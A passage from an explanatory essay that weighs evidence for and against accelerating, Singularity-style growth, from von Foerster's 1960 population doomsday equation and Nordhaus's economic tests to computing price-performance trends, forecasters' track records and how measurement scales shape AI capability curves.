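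That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't answer Schmidhuber's objection, because fifteen modern compilers who shared a bias towards recent events would also agree with one another. A better test would use lists compiled in other centuries. If a list compiled in 1750 showed milestones converging on 1750, the pattern would clearly depend on the observer.

The objection also has limits. Early humans made much the same kind of hand axe for more than a million years, and better records would be very unlikely to reveal inventions from that time as important as writing or the computer. Technology has changed far faster in the last few thousand years than it did then, but we can't tell from the chart how much faster, or whether the acceleration is still going on.

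Kurzweil also cites a similar graph by Modis, but says Modis made it by grouping events from these same lists, so it is not independent confirmation. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis combined twelve sources with a list of his own. He called the results "canonical milestones" and explained that their dates are generally averages of clustered events.

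Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the milestones. A logistic curve also fitted them, and it put the fastest period of change around 1990. An exponential curve implied three recent milestones, which he never saw. Using the logistic curve, Modis expects the next milestone around 2033 and says it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

So far this favours the logistic curve, but only weakly. If the date of a milestone is the average of a cluster, nobody can recognise a recent milestone until its cluster is complete. The AI achievements of 2026 might be the 2033 milestone arriving early or one of the missing three arriving late. Modis complains in *The Singularity Myth* that Kurzweil neglects precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty, but Modis's own milestones also lack precise definitions.

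### Nordmann's grandmother

A different list of milestones can also make progress appear to slow down. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, born in 1956, argues that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw more technological progress than he has. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, antibiotics and most vaccines. He saw men walk on the moon, but little came of it, and the advances he counts in his own lifetime are mainly computers and the contraceptive pill.

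The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson made much the same point in a magazine editorial, arguing that the Singularity has already happened and "we missed it". His mother's generation was born into a world of fires and horses and died in one of electronic networks, but he expected his readers to die in the world they were born into.

These complaints concern how much a new technology changes an ordinary day, which a chart of computing power does not show. But Nordmann's list depends on what he chose to include just as much as Kurzweil's does. One reader of his article shared his impression at first, but gave it up while listing changes since about 1957, including pacemakers, container shipping, medical scanners, satellites and cash machines. A first telephone may feel like a bigger change than a better telephone, but that feeling is a judgement about importance and does not measure how fast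 technology is changing.

Nordmann's one measurement is that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during his grandmother's life, or about 2% a year. Worldwide, deaths before the age of five fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2022, according to United Nations estimates, or nearly 3% a year. Nordmann's comparison holds for a family in a rich country, where little child mortality remained, but for much of the world the faster change came later.

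Nordmann also doubts the productivity chart that believers show, on which output per person rises slowly until about 1750 and then steeply. He thinks it reflects the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, rather than technological progress. He is right that the two are different, but it is hard to see how markets alone could have raised incomes for more than two centuries without better technology.

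### The population equation of 1960

Population figures avoid the problem of deciding what counts as a milestone. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

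"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" has a chart with two logarithmic axes, like Kurzweil's countdown. But it measures time back from a date estimated from the data, rather than from the day the chart was drawn, so the date shouldn't depend on when someone makes the estimate. The paper calculates that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the same doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. If the pattern came only from people remembering recent events better, each ruler would have found a singularity in their own lifetime.

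Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose numbers follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his students thought that people might be different because they can communicate. Humans form coalitions, and eventually the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, which is better at protecting its members and raising their standard of living. The growth rate then rises with the number of people:

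growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. If k is 1, twice as many people grow at twice the rate. The equation has this solution, in which t is the year, t₀ is doomsday and K is another constant:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the twentieth century, and chose the constants that gave the smallest squared errors:

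N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. Since k is so close to 1, this is almost a plain hyperbola, with a doubling time of about half the time left. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula and constants give 0.50.)

The stated error was 5.5 years either way, so the calculation pointed to some time between mid-2021 and mid-2032. Even without that error, a year given to two decimal places covers about four days. The choice of the 13th was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that it was von Foerster's birthday.

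### How long the formula worked

The formula beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to an article in The Independent summarised in bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). It also appeared in textbooks, before a Canadian parliamentary committee and in an abortion case at the US Supreme Court. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the formula's failure to around 1993, when the population began to fall behind the forecast.

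The formula is easy to compare with United Nations estimates, rounded here and taken at the middle of each year.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
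| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 268% | 0.8% |

In 1970 and 1980 there were about 10% more people than the formula predicted. The gap then closed, and the predicted population overtook the actual one around 1993, so the forecast looked excellent just before it failed. The predicted growth rate had already overtaken the actual rate in the mid-1970s. Someone who checked only the number of people would have kept trusting the formula for nearly two decades after its central claim, that growth speeds up as the population rises, had stopped being true.

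The forecast is wrong even if we allow for the margin of error on the doomsday date. With the latest year in that range and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 31 billion people in the middle of 2026.

The mechanism required more people to produce better technology, and better technology to produce more people. The second part failed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Birth rates then fell. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

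*Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter in von Foerster's archive, sent in November 1960 by a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about his paper in Time magazine. She wrote that women around her had no safe way of avoiding pregnancy, and that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster's equation did not allow for women choosing to have fewer children, and it later failed for that reason. He replied to her that he agreed wholeheartedly.

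### Did the authors mean it?

When the date arrived, commentators mostly treated the prediction as an amusing failure and noted how far the worry about population had reversed. A month earlier, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong" and described demographers' concern about falling birth rates in South Korea, Japan and much of Western Europe. The economist Javier Birchenall published a reflection, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, in *Science* itself. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the 1960 paper's modelling innovation and recounting its successes and final failure, but thinks he missed that the paper was tongue-in-cheek.

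Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, says the aim was to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced change on them. MacEachern adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. Von Foerster was himself fooled when *Science* sent him a reader's deadpan letter about the paper. He wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned that the letter was a joke and hurriedly revised his reply.

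The text suggests that the authors didn't expect the world to end. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the first human would have lived 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The closing pages propose a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. Some governments used coercion, most notably China's, but for the most part families became smaller without the mechanism that von Foerster thought would be so difficult to establish.

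Although the paper's date was a joke, the population really had grown faster than exponentially for almost two thousand years, as far as anyone can reconstruct it. The trend was well established and had a plausible mechanism, but it ended within about fifteen years of the paper's publication, while food supplies were still growing, because people changed their behaviour. Anyone who uses a hyperbola to predict the date of the Singularity has to explain why nothing similar will happen again.

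### From people to ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, gave the first half of von Foerster's mechanism an economic basis. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If everybody has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and all its members benefit. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology produces more food and that the population then grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. In the simplest version of his model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

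Kremer tested this against population estimates going back a million years and found that larger populations did generally grow faster until well into the twentieth century. The early figures are rough, and any population whose growth accelerates will show this relationship whatever the cause, so he added a second test. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated several groups of people who had similar technology. If his theory was right, the regions with more land and more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them.

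By 1500, the regions' levels of technology roughly matched the size of their populations. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about five people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with cities and farming but far fewer people for their size, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the inhabitants had died out thousands of years before. This is better evidence for the feedback between population and technology than any curve fitted to the world as a whole, because it compares large populations with small ones. However, five regions make a small sample, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

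Kremer also explained why the pattern broke down. At low incomes, people who become richer have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer. Once technology improved faster than the population could grow, incomes rose and birth rates fell. More people could still produce more ideas, but those ideas no longer led to population growth. Scott Alexander suggests in an essay released by SSC Podcast (2019) that AI could restore this feedback, since a richer economy can build more machines to do research even if its people have fewer children.

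### Smooth acceleration or sudden steps?

Estimates of early world output add little evidence of acceleration beyond the population estimates. Output seems a better series than population because it also reflects rising incomes, but nobody recorded it for most of history. For the centuries before about 1800, economists usually multiply the estimated population by an income per head not far above subsistence, so the acceleration in output mostly repeats the acceleration in population.

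In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted world output with separate periods of roughly constant growth for hunting, farming and industry. *Accelerating change*, an encyclopedia article, gives the doubling time of output as about 250,000 years under hunting, 900 years under farming and 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Across a million years, this series of steps can look very similar to a smooth hyperbola, but it implies that the growth rate stays level for long periods and then jumps, rather than rising continuously.

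The jump to farming made growth roughly 280 times faster, and the jump to industry made it 60 times faster. Another 60-fold jump would make the world economy double every three months, and a 280-fold jump would make it double about every three weeks. Bostrom's figure of two weeks comes from this kind of reasoning. But Hanson has only two jumps to extrapolate from, and he said himself that they are only weak evidence for a third. The pattern also doesn't show when a third jump would come.

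David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fits a model of smooth acceleration to world output since 10,000 BC. Unlike von Foerster, Roodman built random shocks into the equation, so the model produces a range of possible futures rather than a single curve. In his main fit, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047, two years after Kurzweil's date.

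Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the steady growth of recent decades may be less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the model could produce a collapse as well as an explosion. The model's predictions from earlier data were also too low for growth during the Industrial Revolution and too high for growth since about 1970.

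That slowdown is the main evidence against continuing hyperbolic growth. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has lately grown by about 3%. Slower population growth accounts for part of the fall, but growth in output per person has also fallen, from more than 3% a year to about 2%. Even a plain hyperbola ending in 2047 would require growth of nearly 5% in 2026 and 9% in 2036. Hanson's staircase fits the slowdown better because it predicts long periods without acceleration between steps. The smooth model can also accommodate a slowdown for a while if its fitted date is moved later, but each move makes the date less informative.

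### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for the early signs of an explosion. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that he published in final form in 2021, he asked what would have to happen if computers were going to cause one. On the demand side, consumers would have to shift their spending towards information goods, whose prices fall quickly, so that the fastest-improving part of the economy became the largest. On the supply side, machines and software would have to replace workers so easily that capital could keep growing without being held back by a shortage of labour. Each possibility leaves traces in ordinary statistics, and he checked them mainly against American data. These are the main tests:

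| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending would shift towards goods whose prices fall fast | No such shift |
| Productivity growth would speed up | No; it had slowed |
| Capital's share of national income would rise towards 100% | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital would grow ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers and software would become a growing share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
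| Wages would grow faster and faster | No |

In Nordhaus's model, machines replace workers and labor's share of national income shrinks, but output grows so fast that wages still rise at an increasing rate. His two tests on incomes are therefore whether capital's share is rising and whether wage growth is accelerating. Many people take stagnant wages and a rising capital share as a sign of automation, but that combination would pass only the first test.

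When computing becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but not enough to increase its share of their budgets. They spend the savings on health care, education and other things where productivity improves slowly. An economy can therefore grow at an ordinary pace even when one of its industries improves very quickly.

Nordhaus calculated that the two trends that did point towards a singularity would take around a century or more to reach it. That estimate deserves less trust than the individual tests, because he extended slow trends in a straight line, whereas under the hypothesis he was testing they would speed up. His data also end before companies began spending heavily on generative AI, so they can't show whether that spending has changed any of the results.

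## Did the doubters who expected computing and AI to slow down turn out wrong?

Nordhaus found few signs of an explosion in the economy as a whole, but he had earlier found very fast progress in computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), he compared the cost and speed of 253 devices with those of a clerk working by hand. After adjusting for inflation, he found that the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. This makes computing the strongest candidate for a technology in which exponential progress has outlasted its doubters.

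### The price of computing

Before the Second World War, computing improved by only about 3% a year, roughly the average for the economy. Around 1944 the rate rose sharply. Kurzweil's chart of computing power per dollar begins in 1900, so it includes this rise, which is enough to make the curve bend upward even if the growth rate has not kept rising since.

The table continues Nordhaus's series, which ends in 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured ordinary processors (CPUs), which run most software, and graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The figure for AI chips comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. This report converts the growth rates into doubling times.

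| Period | Type of machine | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 3.4 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 21 years |
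| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 1.7 years |

Someone who studied these figures in 1985 would have seen progress slow down in every decade since the war, and a sigmoid would have looked like a sensible fit. But over the next ten years the doubling time fell to about eleven months. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown even in hindsight.

The later rows are harder to compare because they cover chips rather than whole computers and use different tests. The 21-year figure for CPUs is an average of four tests. On three, performance per dollar doubled every six to thirteen years, and on the fourth it fell. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI demand and pandemic chip shortages may have kept prices up. Even so, CPU performance per dollar clearly improved far more slowly than before.

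### What stopped and what continued

For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller without making chips hotter, because smaller transistors used proportionately less power. This relationship, Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stalled soon afterwards because faster chips would have overheated. The clock speed of the median machine in Nordhaus's data had risen tenfold between the 1990s and the early 2000s, to 1.8 billion steps per second. In 2004, Intel sold a chip that ran at 3.8 billion, and the fastest desktop chips today reach only about 6 billion.

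The doubters were right about clock speeds. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lists clock speeds among the exponential trends in Kurzweil's 2005 book, so at least one of those trends was ending as the book came out.

Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and the number of transistors kept rising. People had predicted the end of Moore's law so often that Peter Lee, a research director at Microsoft, joked that the number of predictions doubled every two years. In the 1980s, many engineers thought light could not print circuit lines much narrower than a micrometre. Chipmakers switched to shorter wavelengths and now print lines less than a fiftieth of a micrometre wide.

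But the doubters have a better case on Gordon Moore's original 1965 observation, which was about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* notes that the heads of AMD and Intel, two of the largest chip designers, admit that the law has at least slowed. Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* describes an analysis in which the cost per transistor has not fallen for more than a decade.

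If transistors are no longer getting cheaper, designers have to get more work out of each one. AI chips do this by giving most of their area to the few kinds of arithmetic that neural networks need. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful, which works out to about 37 times the performance per dollar. The gain is much smaller for programs that can't use this arithmetic, so exponential growth has continued for AI but slowed for much other software.

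It has also continued unevenly. Performance per dollar on AI chips grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation. Someone who predicted a lasting slowdown in mid-2024 would have had eighteen months of good evidence, but would have been proved wrong almost immediately.

Kurzweil's supporters and critics read the long record differently. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* describes his trend as continuing essentially unabated from 1900 to 2023. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2023, and even Kurzweil's own data fell short by a factor of about a hundred. That gap is easy to overlook on a chart that covers well over a dozen powers of ten, but it matters for a forecast with a date. Closing it would take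 about eleven years at the recent doubling time of 1.7 years, or about sixteen at the 2.46 years that Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found for an earlier period.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil's succession of computing technologies is a chain of S-curves. In *One Half an Argument* (Edge, 2001), he argued that the pressure to find the next technology grows as the limits of the current one become clear. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and maintain the vacuum.

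Technologies that each level off can together grow almost exponentially. Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, reaches half of that ceiling ten years after the last one reached half of its own, and starts out growing by 65% a year. Their combined output then grows tenfold every decade. An exact exponential would multiply by 3.2 in each half of the decade, while the combined output multiplies by about 2.7 in one half and 3.7 in the other. On a logarithmic chart of a century, few people would notice the difference.

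The long-run growth rate of such a chain depends on how often successors arrive and how much higher their ceilings are. A century of steady growth is therefore evidence that successors have arrived on time, but that growth doesn't cause the next one to arrive. If the latest technology in the example has no successor, total output is only about a tenth lower than it would be with one when that technology reaches half its ceiling. Ten years later, it is 84% lower.

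Kurzweil is right that people look harder for a replacement when a technology nears its limits, but they don't always find one. Chipmakers had every reason to want faster clocks after 2004, but they found no way to keep raising clock speeds at the old rate. Kurzweil was also right that progress in computing would continue, but he expected the wrong successor to flat integrated circuits. In 2001 he thought they had ten to fifteen years left, and he had forecast that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be common in computers by 2019. The lattices weren't common by then, and the chips that train AI in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, which designers have rearranged to do more calculations at once.

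Growth can stop when no new technology replaces one that has reached its limits, as happened with aircraft speed. The first official record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. Propellers improved until they reached their limits, and jets then replaced them. The American SR-71 set the present record for a jet, about 3,530 km/h, in July 1976. Between those dates, the record doubled about every eleven years. If it had kept that pace, it would now be about 85,000 km/h, roughly twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

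Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) attributes the halt partly to the limits of the engines and partly to a lack of economic and political will to build anything better. The lack of will was probably decisive, because an experimental rocket plane had already flown more than twice as fast in 1967, which showed that a successor was physically possible.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They objected that the law of accelerating returns describes what people have achieved so far and is not a physical law, so it will hold only as long as people keep achieving accelerating progress.

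AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the rest of Allen and Greaves's argument. They argued that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

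They doubted that science would understand the brain in time mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases, need more specialised knowledge and have to make their theories more complicated, so each further step in understanding tends to be harder than the last. Brain science would have to speed up enormously to be ready by 2045, but the complexity brake tends to slow it down.

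Kurzweil replied within days. He pointed out that many scientific laws describe regular behaviour that emerges from unpredictable events. For example, the laws of thermodynamics can be used to predict how a gas behaves even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring, because the genome has to contain the instructions for it. He estimated that the whole genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. On software, he cited a standard optimisation problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

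The comparison with a gas is weak because inventors may use up the easy inventions first, whereas the molecules in a sealed container don't run out. The genome argument is better, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand. The evidence on software was Kurzweil's best point, although one optimisation problem can't show that progress towards human-level AI was equally fast.

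Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look right about the brain, since neuroscientists still can't explain in detail how it produces thought. But AI advanced without that explanation. From 2012 onwards, neural networks that learned from large amounts of data overtook hand-designed programs in one field after another, and engineers could build these networks without understanding how the trained versions worked. Better algorithms alone have recently cut the cost of a given level of AI performance to about a third each year. Allen and Greaves's forecast that the Singularity won't arrive by 2045 hasn't failed, since that date is nineteen years away, but the complexity brake has turned out to be a poor reason for believing it.

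### Eighteen times the effort

The brake may apply better to computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors compared growth in transistor density with the research behind it. They divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate the effective number of researchers. By that measure, keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

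Density grew by about 35% a year throughout that time, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took 18 times the research effort it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to growth. With the research force of the early 1970s, density in 2014 would have grown by only about 2% a year.

The trend persisted for people buying computers, who benefited from the exponential growth however many engineers it took. But a forecaster has to ask whether the number of engineers can keep doubling every ten years, as it did over this period. Kurzweil can fairly reply that growing investment is part of his law, and this explains the last half-century well. But his forecast of computing power then depends on a forecast of research budgets, which can't grow faster than the economy forever.

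AI relies even more heavily on growing inputs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for only about 1.4-fold growth a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. If companies stopped increasing their spending, training compute would double about every two years instead of about every five months. It would still grow as fast as Moore's law, but a forecast that extended the fivefold trend would be too high by a factor of twelve after two years.

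### The doubters' record

Some prominent doubts about AI have a publication date, which makes them easier to judge than vague ones. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus magazine. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. Marcus argued that making these networks bigger was not giving them real understanding, and that trustworthy AI would have to combine them with older methods based on explicit symbols and rules.

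At that time, the best language models had a time horizon of less than a minute on software tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours. Marcus was right that language models would keep making confident mistakes. But if he meant his title as a forecast that progress would stop, it was badly wrong.

The next doubts had better evidence. In November 2024 several news organisations reported that AI companies were getting smaller gains from larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of larger models, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

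Two months earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The doubters may well have been right about pretraining at the time, but they were wrong to expect AI as a whole to slow down with it, because reasoning models had already begun the next S-curve.

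Forecasters outside AI have made similar mistakes. Alexander describes a chart that compares the growth of solar power with projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook. The agency repeatedly projected that the expansion would level off, but it continued. The agency does not call its main scenarios forecasts, because they assume that governments will carry out only the policies they have already adopted or announced. But an assumption that fails in the same direction every year is still a poor guide to the future.

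United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates have the same problem. Unlike von Foerster, the UN's demographers could see birth rates falling, but they kept expecting the fall to slow too soon. The fall must eventually level off, because a birth rate can't go below zero. Alexander thinks South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, although Colombia's and Chile's have not. His main example of the problem is a sigmoid that a team from Wharton, an American business school, fitted to AI time horizons in early 2026, shortly before a new model exceeded it.

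Forecasting that a trend will level off now is a bolder claim than it may sound, because it picks the present as the turning point. Someone predicting in 1976 that aircraft speed records would stop rising could have given reasons, since the engines were close to their limits and nobody was paying for new ones. The failed forecasts for solar power and birth rates had no comparable explanation of why each trend should change that year.

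### The believers' record

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made detailed forecasts for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers have graded both sets. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%.

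Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions as correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he considered 89 of them "entirely correct". The article says scoring him is so contentious because much depends on how a grader reads vague wording and divides up the text. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded these as two statements. One grader marked the first false and the second true, so the forecast scored 50% even though there were no intelligent roads.

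The forecasts for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements. About a quarter of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and around two-thirds were "false" or "weakly false", most of them "false". The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality and all judged false. In one of these, Kurzweil predicted that ordinary phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes.

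Many of Kurzweil's forecasts were too early rather than absurd. One reader of Armstrong's assessment pointed out in 2020 that the forecasts about speech recognition and live translation had come true only in the previous few years, and thought Kurzweil had generally done better on software than on hardware and biology. Armstrong considers even 30% accuracy much better than chance, because the forecasts were so specific. But Kurzweil had claimed that exponential trends would let him get the timing right, and his accuracy fell sharply when he looked twenty years ahead instead of ten. He predicted the price of computing more reliably than what people would do with it, and his forecast for 2045 depends on getting both right.

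Other believers have instead predicted too little progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. She had deliberately forecast more than the long-run trend implied, which was somewhat less than 20 hours. The best model at the time managed about five. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

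The evidence for Cotra's revision was noisy. The test included only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the plausible range for the new model ran from about 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of those 19 tasks at least once. Cotra takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously and had tried to allow for faster progress, yet within about a month she thought she hadn't allowed for enough. Her underestimate is good evidence that AI was improving quickly in early 2026, but one surprising model isn't enough to conclude that the growth rate will keep rising.

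### Why famous trends are the ones that lasted

The failed predictions that Moore's law would end don't show that doubters are usually wrong, since people talk about Moore's law because it lasted. Suppose that 1,000 technologies start improving exponentially and that each has a 50% chance of stalling in any decade. After fifty years, about 31 are still improving. Every earlier prediction that one of those 31 had stalled was wrong, but each still has a 50% chance of stalling in the next decade.

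Some trends are sturdier than others, and those that have already lasted a long time are more likely to be sturdy. A long run is therefore some evidence that a trend will continue. This is the idea behind Lindy's law, which Alexander recommends when nobody understands a trend's causes. It gives a reason to expect more growth, but a much weaker one than a list of experts who wrongly predicted a slowdown suggests.

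The charts are selective in the same way. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's update of Kurzweil's graph, shows only the machines that offered the most computing per dollar, and mentions thousands of "invisible dots" below them. It leaves out everything Intel made in the previous thirteen years. When one type of chip falls behind, the line moves to another. This is a reasonable way to show what the best available machine can do, but it hides how many technologies slowed down.

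Selection bias also makes the doubters look worse than they are. People still quote those who underestimated the computer, but rarely those who correctly doubted that supersonic airliners would replace ordinary ones, because supersonic airliners are mostly forgotten.

A fairer test is to see what happened to trends that somebody chose in advance. Kurzweil's 2005 book provides a small sample, and several of the trends he picked to illustrate his law slowed or stalled within about ten years. Besides clock speeds, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* mentions the book's charts of internet hosts, hard-drive storage per dollar and the growth of GenBank, a public archive of DNA sequences. Clock speeds stalled almost at once. The number of internet hosts levelled off at about a billion in the 2010s, and the price of hard-drive storage has fallen much more slowly since about 2010. GenBank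 has kept growing exponentially. Computing power per dollar, on which Kurzweil's date for the Singularity depends, kept growing, but too slowly to stay on his schedule.

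## Does the shape of the curve depend on what is measured?

Anyone can check whether computing power per dollar has doubled by counting operations and dollars, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Exponential growth is repeated multiplication, which only makes sense on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. Neither Celsius nor Fahrenheit has a true zero, so warming a room from 10 °C to 20 °C doubles its temperature in Celsius but raises it by only 36% in Fahrenheit, from 50 °F to 68 °F. The claim that AI capability is growing exponentially is likewise neither true nor false until someone chooses a unit for capability.

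### What a change of scale can do

A chart-maker can make any curve that keeps rising look straight, accelerating or slowing by stretching or squeezing parts of the vertical axis. Relabelling each height with the date when the curve reached it makes the curve straight. The three columns of scores below describe the same five years of progress.

| Year | Score | Logarithm of the score (base 2) | Square root of that logarithm |
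|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, and this score has to level off because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose that models improve by the same amount every year, and that their yearly scores on a test are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The score more than doubles annually at first, but rises by only three points in the last year. An observer might conclude that progress took off and then stalled, although its pace never changed. Faster improvement would only have made the score level off sooner.

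Near 100%, the failure rate is more useful than the success rate. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points and going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, but each step cuts failures tenfold.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids the ceiling by measuring tasks by the hours of human work they take. This method and the seven-month doubling time both come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

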